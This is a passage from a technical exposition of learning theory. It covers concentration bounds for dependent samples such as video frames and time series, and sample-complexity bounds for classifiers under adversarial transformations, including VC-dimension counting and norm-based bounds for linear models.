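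The proof by Ralaivola and colleagues requires every set of unconnected examples to be jointly independent, but they leave out an edge whenever two examples are independent, which ensures only pairwise independence. A coin example shows why this is not enough. If we flip ten fair coins and record, for each non-empty subset of them, whether the number of heads is odd or even, any two of the 1,023 records are independent. Yet all the records are "even" if every coin lands tails, which has probability 1/1,024. If the records were jointly independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put that probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The theorem of Viallard and colleagues avoids this problem because their original examples are jointly independent.

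The next step is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The examples of each colour are then independent. A more flexible method, fractional colouring, gives weights to sets of vertices with no edges between them, so that the weights of the sets containing each vertex sum to 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional chromatic number, χ_f. A ring of five vertices needs three colours, but giving a weight of 1/2 to each of its five pairs of non-adjacent vertices makes the total 2.5.

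χ_f is hard to compute in general, but it is at least the size of the largest set of vertices in which every two share an edge, and at most one more than the largest number of edges at any vertex.

In 2004 Svante Janson extended Hoeffding's inequality to such graphs. If each Xᵢ lies in an interval of length cᵢ and Sₙ is their sum, then

$$P\big(S_n-\mathbb{E}[S_n]\ge s\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\chi_f\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\right)$$

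For losses between 0 and 1, the effective sample size is n/χ_f. The proof writes the deviation of the sum as a weighted sum of deviations D_k, one for each independent set, with weights w_k. For any positive numbers p_k that sum to 1, the convexity of the exponential gives

$$\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_k w_kD_k\Big)\le\sum_k p_k\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda w_k}{p_k}D_k\Big)$$

This step holds no matter how the sets depend on one another. The examples within each set are independent, so Hoeffding's calculation bounds each expectation on the right. We then choose p_k to make these bounds equal and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives the factor χ_f.

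The 499,500 pairs in the face-matching test can be coloured with 999 colours by following the schedule of a round-robin tournament, in which 1,000 players meet in 999 rounds of 500 matches. Each photograph is a player and each round is a colour, so no two pairs of the same colour share a photograph. Fewer colours are not enough, because the 999 pairs that contain any one photograph are all connected to each other. The effective sample size is therefore 499,500/999 = 500, and the margin is 0.055. Treating the pairs as independent would give a margin of 0.0017.

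A sample of 10,000 video frames might come from 200 independent clips of 50 frames each. If frames within a clip may depend on one another in any way, χ_f = 50. The effective sample size is then 10,000/50 = 200, and the margin is 0.087, compared with 0.012 for 10,000 independent frames. Lengthening the clips without adding more of them would not reduce the margin.

Janson's inequality can give a needlessly wide margin when the clips differ in length. Suppose the 10,000 items are 9,000 unrelated photographs and one clip of 1,000 frames. Then χ_f = 1,000, the effective sample size is 10 and the margin is 0.39. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with the whole clip as a single term of range 1,000 lowers the margin to 0.12. If the tester instead averages the loss over the clip's frames and counts the clip as one example among 9,001, the margin falls to 0.013. This estimates the same risk as long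 as each frame, taken alone, has the same distribution as the photographs.

Grouping also gives a tighter bound in an example from *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (Zhang, 2021), where three of nine variables depend on one another and the other six are independent. If every variable has a range of 1, the denominator in Janson's bound is 27. Zhang's refinement, which allows some edges inside the sets, lowers it to 20.25. Grouping the three dependent variables into one variable of range 3 and applying Hoeffding's inequality gives a denominator of 3² + 6 = 15.

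### McDiarmid's inequality on a graph

Functions other than averages need a different extension. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved the first one for dependency graphs in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*. They start with trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. They pick a root and reveal the variables one at a time, from the outer branches inwards. Revealing Xᵢ changes the conditional expectation of f in two ways: it fixes one argument of f, and it gives information about the parent Xⱼ, the next variable towards the root. It reveals nothing more about the other variables still to come. The change in the expectation therefore has a range of at most cᵢ + cⱼ, compared with cᵢ in McDiarmid's original proof.

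For other graphs, merge vertices into groups until the graph of groups consists of separate trees. If each example can change f by at most c, a group of b examples can change it by at most bc. The inequality becomes

$$P\big(f-\mathbb{E}[f]\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\Lambda c^2}\right)$$

where Λ adds up, over all edges between groups, the squared number of examples in the two groups together, plus the squared size of the smallest group in each tree. With c = 1/n, the effective sample size is n²/Λ. The table compares the two inequalities for 10,000 examples. Its figure for the grid uses a grouping by diagonals from Zhang and colleagues, and the one for the sequence uses blocks of 50 from Zhang.

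| Dependence among 10,000 examples | Effective size for averages (Janson) | Effective size for other functions (McDiarmid type) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate clips of 50 frames | 200 | 200 |
| A chain with edges only between neighbours | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| A 100 × 100 grid of map tiles with edges between adjacent tiles | 5,000 | 37 |
| A sequence in which dependence lasts for 50 steps | 196 | 50 |

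The loss is severe on the grid, but the bounds on worst-case risk can usually avoid it. For the fixed-transformation risk of one classifier, the earlier argument using the classifier's worst transformation t_h still works if Janson's inequality replaces Hoeffding's, and it gives a margin of √(χ_f log(1/δ)/(2n)).

For an infinite class, the largest gap between true and empirical risk is at most a weighted sum of the largest gaps on the independent sets. The ghost-sample argument works within each set, and the convexity step from Janson's proof combines them. In the notation used here, the resulting bound in the survey by Zhang and Amini is

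$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)+2\,\mathfrak{R}^*_n(G)+\sqrt{\frac{\chi_f\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The fractional Rademacher complexity 𝔑*ₙ(G) takes a separate supremum over each independent set:

$$\mathfrak{R}^*_n(G)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{S,\sigma}\Big[\sum_k w_k\sup_{g\in G}\sum_{i\in I_k}\sigma_i g(z_i)\Big]$$

where I_k is the kth set. For a finite class, Massart's lemma bounds it by √(2χ_f log|H|/n), so n/χ_f replaces n in both terms.

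### Time series

In a continuous recording, dependence between frames usually weakens as the gap between them grows, without ever disappearing, so every pair of frames needs an edge and χ_f = n. Mixing coefficients measure how fast the dependence weakens. For a stationary sequence, whose distribution does not change over time, the coefficient φ(a) is the largest change that knowledge of the past can make to the probability of any event at least a steps later. The coefficient β(a) is the average, over possible pasts, of the largest such change for each past, so it is never larger than φ(a).

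Suppose each frame repeats the previous one with probability 0.95 and otherwise shows a new, independent scene. The past helps predict what happens *a* steps later only if no new scene has started by then, so both coefficients are at most 0.95ᵃ.

The blocking argument of Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (2008), turns such a sequence into nearly independent pieces:

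1. Cut the n examples into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Any two neighbouring odd blocks now have a gap of a examples between them.
2. Replace the odd blocks with independent blocks that have the same distributions. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
3. Apply McDiarmid's inequality with each block as one variable. Changing a block changes the largest gap between true and empirical risk by at most 1/μ.
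4. Do the same for the even blocks. The largest gap on the full sample can exceed ε only if the gap on one of the two halves does.

The resulting confidence term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$$

and the complexity term is the one for μ independent examples. With 10,000 frames and blocks of 200, μ = 25. The correction to δ is only 0.0017, and the margin for one fixed classifier is 0.27. Blocks of 100 would double μ, but the correction would be 0.58, which is larger than δ, so there would be no bound at all.

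Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, avoid blocks by returning to the successive forecasts in McDiarmid's proof. Learning the ith example can now change the forecast through every later example. Let η_ij be the largest change that the value of example i can make, given the earlier examples, to the distribution of everything from example j onwards. If each argument can change f by at most c, the ith revision has a range of at most

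$$c\,\Big(1+\sum_{j=i+1}^n\eta_{ij}\Big)$$

In the video example, η_ij is at most 0.95^(j−i), so the bracket is at most 20. McDiarmid's inequality squares the ranges, so the effective sample size is 10,000/400 = 25, which gives a margin of 0.24. The constant in the exponent of the published inequality is four times worse. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) removes that factor by using McDiarmid's general form, and bounds the bracket by 1 + 2Σφ(j). This bound is easier to use but looser. Here it is 39 instead of 20, which reduces the effective sample size to about 7.

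Both methods give much wider margins than necessary in this example. The recording contains about 500 scenes, and a tester who can see where each one starts can keep one frame per scene, which gives a margin of 0.055.

The martingale bound also needs dependence to fade quickly. If φ(a) falls only as 1/√a, then 1 + 2Σφ(j) grows roughly as 4√n. Its square then grows in proportion to n, so the effective sample size stays below 1 however long the recording is. *Convergence of the adapted empirical measure for mixing observations* (2025) uses the martingale method with a modified η coefficient and likewise notes that the method needs a stronger condition than φ-mixing, which requires only that φ(a) tends to 0.

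Mohri and Rostamizadeh say that the coefficients can be estimated in some cases, such as Gaussian and Markov processes, but according to *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023), β(a) is often unknown and difficult to estimate from the data. Underestimating it makes the bound invalid. Another option is to assume Dobrushin's condition, which limits the total influence of all the other examples on any one of them. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) reports that when a time series satisfies this condition, learning needs far fewer examples than the blocking bound suggests.

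These margins apply to the risk on a new example independent of the recording. The next frame in the video example is not independent, because it repeats the last recorded frame with probability 0.95. For a fixed classifier, the expected loss *a* steps after the recording ends, given the recording, differs from the ordinary risk by at most φ(*a*). In the video example, the difference is at most 0.006 after 100 frames.

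### Worst-case losses and attacks on whole clips

The set of transformations does not change these effective sample sizes, because for a fixed classifier each clean example still contributes one worst-case loss between 0 and 1, which depends only on that example. If two groups of examples are independent, their worst-case losses are too, and therefore a dependency graph for the examples is also one for the losses. The mixing coefficients of the losses are no larger than those of the examples, because any event about the losses is also an event about the examples. A classifier trained on the sample needs a uniform bound, as before.

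Clips also let the tester study an attacker who must apply the same transformation to every frame of a clip but can choose a new one for the next clip. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't change it between frames, but can design a new one for the next sign. The worst-case loss of a clip is then the largest average loss over its frames that any single transformation can cause. For clips of equal length, the expected value of this loss lies between the fixed-transformation risk and the per-example risk. Each clip again contributes one number between 0 and 1, so 200 independent clips give the same margin of 0.087.

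## Counting arguments: finite sets of transformations and VC dimension

When H is infinite, the margin for a trained classifier depends on how many patterns of losses H can produce on the sample. An adversary can increase this number, because classifiers that agree on every clean example may disagree on the transformed versions. If each example has finitely many versions, the VC dimension of H still limits the number of patterns. The counting below assumes binary classifiers and the 0–1 loss.

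### Counting the labellings

A class with VC dimension d cannot label more than d points in every possible way. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, from 1972, limits how many labellings it can produce on a larger set. For m ≥ d points, the number is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}\le\Big(\frac{em}{d}\Big)^d$$

This grows as a power of m, whereas the number of conceivable labellings, 2ᵐ, grows exponentially.

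For the per-example risk, suppose the adversary can turn each input into any of k versions. A sample of n clean examples then gives nk points. The labels that a classifier gives to these points determine all n of its worst-case losses, so H produces at most (enk/d)^d patterns of worst-case losses. If it could produce all 2ⁿ patterns on some n examples, then 2ⁿ ≤ (enk/d)^d, or

$$\frac nd\le\log_2(ek)+\log_2\frac nd$$

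For every positive u, log₂u is at most u/2 + 0.09. Applying this to the last term gives n ≤ d(2 log₂k + 3.1), so the class of worst-case losses has a VC dimension at most of order d log k for k ≥ 2. In a doctoral thesis, Attias proves a bound of the same order and deduces that about (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring the trained classifier within ε of the best in H. If some classifier in H has a worst-case risk of 0, the ε² in the denominator becomes ε and the first term gains a factor of log(1/ε).

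For the fixed-transformation risk, each of the k transformations turns the sample into n points, which H can label in at most (en/d)^d ways, so there are at most k(en/d)^d labellings in total. Here k is not raised to the power d, and the same calculation gives n ≤ 3.1d + 2 log₂k. Montasser and colleagues derive the order d + log k this way.

The table below gives results for d = 10 and k = 100. The middle columns show the largest number of examples for which the count does not rule out that every pattern occurs. The margins come from Massart's lemma, applied after subtracting 1/2 from each loss, and the first of the final forms of the McDiarmid bound, at δ = 0.05.

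| Adversary | Limit from (em/d)^d | Limit from the exact sum | Margin at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 0.138 |
| One of 100 transformations for all inputs | 41 | 34 | 0.142 |
| One of 100 transformations for each input | 116 | 112 | 0.170 |

The margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of the count, so adding transformations increases it only slightly. With 10,000 transformations instead of 100, the last two margins would be 0.145 and 0.197.

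The factor of log k is sometimes unavoidable. Take n examples with the label +1, and give each input k = 2ⁿ versions, one for every subset A of the examples, with all versions distinct. Let the classifier h_A output −1 only on version A of each example in A. No two of these classifiers output −1 at the same point, so the class cannot label two points in all four ways, and its VC dimension is 1. But the worst-case loss of h_A is 1 on the examples in A and 0 on the rest, so as A varies, the worst-case losses form every pattern of 0s and 1s on the n = log₂k examples. Combining d separate copies of this construction gives a class with VC dimension d whose worst-case losses form every pattern on d log₂k examples. If k is unbounded, so is this number of examples, which is why uniform convergence can fail for unrestricted perturbations.

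### Mixtures of classifiers

Counting does not work directly for a learner who draws a classifier at random from a mixture. The expected loss on each example can be any number between 0 and 1, so a sample can have infinitely many patterns of losses. Suppose each classifier in H outputs +1 at a single point and −1 everywhere else, so H has VC dimension 1. On examples labelled −1, an equal mixture of N of these classifiers has loss 1/N at N points of our choice and 0 elsewhere. Mixtures can therefore single out any subset of the sample, but if the subset is large, the differences in loss are small. A useful bound must account for the size of these differences.

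For the fixed-transformation risk, a mixture of classifiers needs no wider margin than a single classifier, because a margin that holds for every classifier in the mixture under every transformation also holds for the average of their losses. Montasser and colleagues therefore need a sample of the same order for the mixture their algorithm finds as for a single classifier.

For the per-example risk, the worst-case loss of a mixture can be lower than the average of its members' worst-case losses, as in the earlier coin flip between two classifiers that fail on opposite tilts. Attias and colleagues handle such mixtures as follows:

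1. List the k versions of each input in a fixed order. For each position j, let F_j be the class of losses on the jth version, with one function for each h in H. Its VC dimension is at most d.
2. The loss of a mixture on the jth version is a weighted average of functions in F_j. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of F_j.
3. The worst-case loss of the mixture is the largest of these k averages. It therefore belongs to the class of k-fold maxima, which contains the maximum of every choice of one function from each convex hull.
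4. Bound the Rademacher complexity of this class and use it in the McDiarmid bound.

The 2018 version of their paper arrives at a sample size of order

$$\frac{k\log k\cdot \mathrm{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The factor of k arises because step 3 enlarges the class. The learner has only one mixture, but k-fold maxima allow a different one for each position in the list. Even without mixing, k separate choices of classifier could produce up to (en/d)^(dk) patterns, which gives a VC dimension of order dk log k.

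This sample size cannot be right for k = 1. The adversary then has no choice, and if the only version of each input is the input itself, the problem is ordinary classification. But log 1 = 0, so the formula no longer depends on VC(H). For ordinary classification, the required sample is known to grow in proportion to the VC dimension, with matching upper and lower bounds, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains in its review of the theory. When no classifier in H is perfect, the lower bound is of order VC(H)/ε². The version that Attias and colleagues published in 2022 replaces k log k · VC(H) with

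$$k\,\mathrm{VC}(H)\,\log^{3/2+\alpha}\big(k\,\mathrm{VC}(H)\big)$$

for any α > 0. At k = 1 this is at least VC(H) once the VC dimension is 3 or more, so it is consistent with the lower bound. (If VC(H) is also 1, the logarithm is again 0, and the formula needs a constant added.) The order d log k for single classifiers has the same problem at k = 1, which is why it needs k ≥ 2.

Attias compares this result with a bound from sample compression, which applies when the learner's output can be reconstructed from a few training examples. Ignoring logarithms of d and 1/ε, the compression bound for mixtures requires about d log k/ε⁴ examples, and the bound from k-fold maxima requires about kd/ε². With k = 100, the k-fold maxima bound requires fewer examples once ε is below about 0.2, if the hidden constants are similar. For a majority vote, d log k/ε² examples are enough, but a guarantee for the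 vote gives only a weak guarantee for the mixture. If 51% of the classifiers are right whatever the adversary does, the vote is never wrong, but a classifier drawn at random could be wrong 49% of the time.

Attias leaves open whether about d log k/ε² examples are also enough for mixtures. They are, up to logarithmic factors. The proof approximates the single mixture on all nk points at once, instead of allowing a separate mixture for each position.

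The classifiers can label the nk points in at most M = (enk/d)^d ways. For any accuracy γ, by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the nk points, some sample of slightly more than log(2nk)/(2γ²) classifiers from the mixture has an average loss within γ of the mixture's loss at every point. Its worst-case losses are then also within γ of the mixture's. The logarithm of the number of such averages is about log M · log(2nk)/(2γ²).

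Using one fixed accuracy leads back to a sample size with ε⁴ in the denominator. Instead, let γ take the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to about 1/√n, and write the mixture's worst-case losses as a coarse approximation plus a series of corrections. At accuracy γ, each correction is at most 3γ per example, so its vector has length at most 3γ√n. By Massart's lemma, the corrections at this level add at most about

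$$3\sqrt{\frac{2\log M\,\log(2nk)}{n}}$$

to the Rademacher complexity. The accuracy γ has cancelled, because finer corrections are more numerous but smaller. There are only about ½ log₂n levels, so the total is √(d/n) times some logarithms. The required sample is then of order d/ε², again times logarithms, and it grows with k only as log²k. With d = 10 and a million examples, going from 100 versions to 10,000 multiplies log M · log(2nk) by about 1.6, whereas a bound proportional to k would grow a hundredfold.

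However, the constants in this bound are so large that it is vacuous for the earlier example of 1,000 classifiers, two corruptions and 30,000 examples. Adding the complexities of the two classes gave a margin of 0.05 for the same example.

### Infinite sets of transformations

Rotations through every angle up to 30° form an infinite set, so we cannot count them. For the fixed-transformation risk, Montasser and colleagues instead treat each pair of a classifier and a transformation as a new classifier, which transforms the input and then labels it. These pairs make up the composed class:

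$$H\circ T=\{x\mapsto h(t(x)) : h\in H,\ t\in T\}$$

Their Theorem 2.1 states that if ĥ has the smallest empirical fixed-transformation risk in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true risk is within ε of the best in H, given a sample of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H\circ T)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The composed classifiers act on clean inputs, so standard VC theory applies to them. With a sample of this order, the true error of every h under every t is within ε/2 of its empirical error. The true and empirical fixed-transformation risks of each classifier therefore also differ by at most ε/2, and the theorem follows from the earlier comparison of ĥ with the best classifier in H.

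The composed class can have a much larger VC dimension than H, and Montasser and colleagues show that in the worst case no proper learner can avoid needing the extra samples. The theorem is therefore most useful when we can bound the dimension of the composed class, which they do for three kinds of infinite or very large T.

**Linear transformations.** Rotating or shifting a picture is a linear operation on its list of pixel values if each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of old ones. Suppose every classifier in H multiplies the input by a matrix W and then applies some function f, which could be the remaining layers of a neural network. For a linear transformation t,

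$$h(t(x))=f(W\,t(x))=f\big((Wt)\,x\big)$$

The product Wt is a matrix of the same shape as W. If H allows every such matrix in the first layer, then h∘t belongs to H. The composed class is then no larger than H, so linear transformations, even infinitely many, do not increase the VC dimension.

The first layer has to be unrestricted. Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the models that the lemma covers, but a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, and combining it with a rotation generally gives a layer that isn't convolutional. The lemma's proof then fails, although the VC dimension of a larger class with an unrestricted first layer is still a valid bound. When the first layer is restricted, composing the class with linear transformations can raise its VC dimension. For example, a class containing only the classifier that outputs the first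 of 100 bits has VC dimension 0. Composing that classifier with the 100 cyclic shifts, which are linear, gives 100 classifiers that each read a different bit, and these have a VC dimension of 6.

Adding a fixed pattern v to every picture isn't strictly linear, but the lemma still applies if the first layer also has an unrestricted bias, a constant added to its output, because W(x + v) = Wx + Wv and the bias can absorb Wv.

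If the transformations and classifiers are all neural networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, composing a classifier with a transformation gives a deeper network of the same kind. Montasser and colleagues use a bound on the VC dimension of networks with depth L and P parameters, which is of order L P log P. Suppose the classifier has 10 layers and a million parameters, and T contains networks of the same size. Composition doubles both the depth and the number of parameters, so the bound rises by a factor of about 4.2. The bound covers every network in T, including a generator trained on the same sample. But L P log P is about 580 million for the composed network, so the bound is useless for ordinary sample sizes.

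**Strings of bits.** For inputs of p bits, let T_i be the class of functions that compute the ith bit of the transformed string, one for each t in T. Montasser and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{VC}(H\circ T)\le O(\log p)\Big(\mathrm{VC}(H)+\sum_{i=1}^p\mathrm{VC}(T_i)\Big)$$

Strings of p bits have only finitely many transformations, so the bound d + log k also applies. Which bound is better depends on T. In one experiment, the label is the parity of 18 bits, which no reordering of the bits can change. There are 18! reorderings, so log₂k is about 53. Each output bit can be any of the 18 input bits, so each T_i has a VC dimension of 4. These sum to 72 even before multiplying by log p, so counting the transformations gives the better bound. For the two-layer network in that experiment, reorderings add no complexity, because they are linear and the network's first layer is unrestricted. If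 instead each output bit can be any linear threshold function of 100 input bits, log₂k is at least 495,000. The VC dimensions of the T_i sum to only 10,100, so the bit-by-bit bound is better, at about 47,000 times a constant.

A large T can also make the worst-case risk a poor target for training. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three transformations, under which one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49%, and another has an error of 49% under all three. Both have a worst-case risk of 49%, so a learner who minimises this risk has no reason to prefer the first. They propose choosing the classifier with a sample error of at most ε under as many transformations as possible. Its true error is then at most 3ε under at least as many transformations as any classifier in H can handle with a true error of ε/3. The sample size is of order

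$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H\circ T)\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The denominator is ε rather than ε² because an average of 0–1 losses varies less when errors are rare. If the composed class has a VC dimension of 10 and a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 examples under some transformation, the bound used for this result implies with 95% confidence that the classifier's true error under that transformation is at most 3.6%.

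Knowing the transformations can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs, if the goal is low error on inputs that no adversary has transformed. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) studies groups of transformations that preserve labels, such as rotations by multiples of a fixed angle. All versions of a picture then have the same label, so it is enough to count how the class can label pictures that are not versions of one another. The resulting dimensions never exceed VC(H) and can be far smaller. For example, if a class can label all n rotated versions of k pictures in every way, its VC dimension is at least nk, but only k of those pictures count as separate.

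### Linear classifiers under norm-bounded attack

The composed class does not help with the per-example risk, because the adversary can choose a different transformation for each input. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, replace each classifier with a corrupted version. This version outputs +1 or −1 if the original classifier gives that label to every input the adversary can reach, and otherwise outputs a third symbol that always counts as an error. The ordinary risk of the corrupted classifier equals the per-example risk of the original. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. It replaces the usual VC dimension in the sample-size bound.

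Linear classifiers on inputs of p numbers have ordinary VC dimension p + 1. Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension is also p + 1 when the adversary can add a vector of limited norm to each input. The set of possible changes is infinite, so the bound d log k is of no use here.

To see why the dimension does not rise, take p + 2 labelled examples. A classifier with weights a and threshold b gives example i the signed score uᵢ = yᵢ(a·xᵢ − b). The adversary can lower every signed score by up to the same amount N, which depends only on a, so the classifier stays correct on example i under attack exactly when uᵢ > N. The p + 2 scores depend linearly on p + 1 numbers (the weights and the threshold), so some coefficients wᵢ, not all zero, satisfy Σwᵢuᵢ = 0 for every classifier. We can assume that these coefficients sum to at least 0, since otherwise we can reverse all their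 signs.

Now suppose some classifier withstands the attack on exactly those examples with a positive coefficient. Each of these has uᵢ > N, and each of the others has uᵢ ≤ N, so

$$\sum_i w_iu_i>N\sum_i w_i\ge0$$

This contradicts Σwᵢuᵢ = 0, so no classifier produces this pattern, and the dimension is at most p + 1. It can't be smaller, because linear classifiers can label some set of p + 1 points in every way, and we can spread these points so far apart that the attack makes no difference.

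The dimension falls if the adversary can change the input without limit in some directions. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 colour values, it is 3,073 when all changes are limited in size. It falls to 2,998 if the adversary can also set the 75 values in a fixed 5-by-5 patch to any numbers, because any classifier that gives weight to the patch is then always wrong.

For other classes, Cullina and colleagues show that the adversarial dimension can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one. The adversarial dimension can be small even when the classifiers are not robust. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, every classifier that uses both labels is always wrong. Only three patterns of errors are possible on any sample, one for each constant classifier and one for all the rest, so the dimension is at most 1. The empirical risk is therefore a good estimate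 of the true risk, but the true risk may be high for every classifier in the class.

Linear classifiers have the same VC dimension with or without a norm-bounded attack, so the guarantee is equally weak in both cases. With 10,000 examples from CIFAR-10, the VC margin is about 2.7, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 26 million examples.

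## Norm-based bounds for linear classifiers and neural networks

The VC margin for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 is so wide because VC dimension depends on the number of coordinates and not on the size of the weights. Norm-based bounds instead limit the size of the weights and compare it with the signed scores the classifier achieves. The contraction lemma has already reduced the problem to one quantity, the Rademacher complexity 𝔑_S(F̃) of the worst signed scores. Below, d is the number of input coordinates, not the VC dimension.

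The p-norm, ‖w‖_p = (Σ|w_k|^p)^(1/p) for any p ≥ 1, measures the size of a weight vector w. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length, and ‖w‖_∞ is the largest absolute weight. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε may change every coordinate of the input by up to ε.

### The linear case

A linear classifier has the score ⟨w, x⟩ = Σw_k x_k. To lower the signed score y⟨w, x⟩, the adversary moves each coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, which costs the classifier ε|w_k|. The coordinates do not interfere with one another, so

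$$\inf_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x'\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, which makes the complexity easy to bound. Let F contain all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, and let s be the sum of the random signs σᵢ. Then

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F)=\frac1n\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{w}\Big(\sum_i\sigma_iy_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon s\|w\|_1\Big)\Big]\le\mathfrak{R}_S(F)+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_w\,(-s\|w\|_1)\Big]$$

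The labels drop out of the first term because σᵢyᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. In the last term, the best choice is w = 0 when s is positive. When s is negative, it is the w with the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class. By Hölder's inequality that largest value is W d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and a vector with all weights equal in size attains it. The last term is therefore εW d^(1/q) 𝔼|s|/(2n), and 𝔼|s| is at most √n. Theorem 2 of Yin and colleagues gives the bound with twice this constant:

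$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F)\le\mathfrak{R}_S(F)+\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

Khim and Loh have the smaller constant, with a factor of 1/2 on the attack term.

The theorem also has a matching lower bound. For some universal constant c between 0 and 1,

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F)\ge\max\Big\{\mathfrak{R}_S(F),\ c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}$$

To prove the first part, we pair each set of signs with its negative. If w gives the largest clean sum under one set, we use w there and −w under the other. The two penalties cancel, so the two values average to the clean value. For the second part, we use w = 0 when s is positive. When s is negative, we use weights of equal magnitude, with signs chosen to make the clean sum at least 0. This gives εW d^(1/q) 𝔼|s|/(2n) again, and since 𝔼|s| is at least √(n/2), any c up to 0.35 works.

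The proof by Yin and colleagues uses a supposedly exact formula for 𝔑_S(F̃) that sometimes gives too large a value. For a single example with x = 0.05, y = +1, σ = +1, ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the maximum over w is 0, reached at w = 0, but the formula gives 0.05. The theorem still holds with a smaller constant c.

Yin and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose images have 784 pixels. For d = 784, ε = 0.1, W = 1 and n = 10,000, the added term is 0.028 for p = 2 and 0.001 for p = 1. Computing 𝔼|s| exactly lowers these to 0.011 and 0.0004.

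### What the dimension factor means

The comparison between 0.028 and 0.001 overstates the advantage of p = 1, because the two values are for different classes. A vector of 784 equal weights with ‖w‖₂ = 1 has ‖w‖₁ = 28, so the class for p = 1 needs W = 28 to include it, and the added term is again 0.028. Constraining ‖w‖₁ helps when a good classifier uses few pixels. With ten nonzero weights and ‖w‖₂ = 1, ‖w‖₁ is at most 3.2 and the added term is at most 0.0032.

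The factor √d for p = 2 arises because the attack is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm and the weights in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 can move a 784-pixel image by a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Khim and Loh treat attacks bounded in any norm. If the attack is bounded in the Euclidean norm, the penalty is ε‖w‖₂ and the added term is at most εW/(2√n), which does not depend on d.

The clean complexity for p = 2 is at most WB/√n, where B is the largest Euclidean length of an input. With B = 10 this bound is 0.1, about nine times the exact attack term. For p = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, Massart's lemma bounds the clean complexity by W√(2 log(2d)/n), or 0.038, so the bound still depends on the dimension d through a logarithm.

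The attack also raises the error on the sample, and this effect is far larger than the effect on the complexity term. With ‖w‖₂ = 1 and equal weights, the attack lowers every signed score by 2.8, and no clean signed score can exceed 10. If γ = 1, every example with a clean signed score of 3.8 or less counts as an error in the margin bound, while the complexity term rises by only 0.022.

Yin and colleagues conclude that a polynomial dependence on dimension is unavoidable for p > 1. This is true of the scores but does not follow for the errors, because the contraction lemma gives only an upper bound on the complexity of the losses. For example, if ε is so large that every classifier in F fails on every input, the worst-case losses are all 1 and their complexity is 0, even though the complexity of the scores grows with ε.

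For p = 2, we can remove the dimension from the bound by restricting F to classifiers with ε‖w‖₁ ≤ WB. A classifier that withstands the attack on even one possible input satisfies ε‖w‖₁ < y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ WB, so the restriction excludes only classifiers whose worst-case loss is 1 everywhere. Their true and empirical risks agree, so they need no generalisation bound. The restriction caps the added term at WB/(2√n), half the clean bound, whatever the dimension. With ε = 0.1 and B = 10, the cap takes effect above 10,000 coordinates. This fits the result of Cullina and colleagues that norm-bounded attacks leave the VC dimension of linear classifiers unchanged.

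With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class, and the attack can raise a rival class's score relative to the correct class's by ε‖w_rival − w_correct‖₁. Yin and colleagues prove a bound for this case in which the attack adds 2WK^(3/2)εd^(1/q)/(γ√n). With ten classes, γ = 1 and the earlier values for the other parameters, this term is 1.8 for p = 2, which makes the bound vacuous, and 0.063 for p = 1.

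### Networks and surrogate losses

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs that turn on the same neurons. The linear formula applies within one region, but the permitted inputs may span very many regions, each with its own weights. A network with 100 hidden neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on–off patterns. The inner maximum therefore has no usable formula, and finding it means maximising a function that can have many local peaks.

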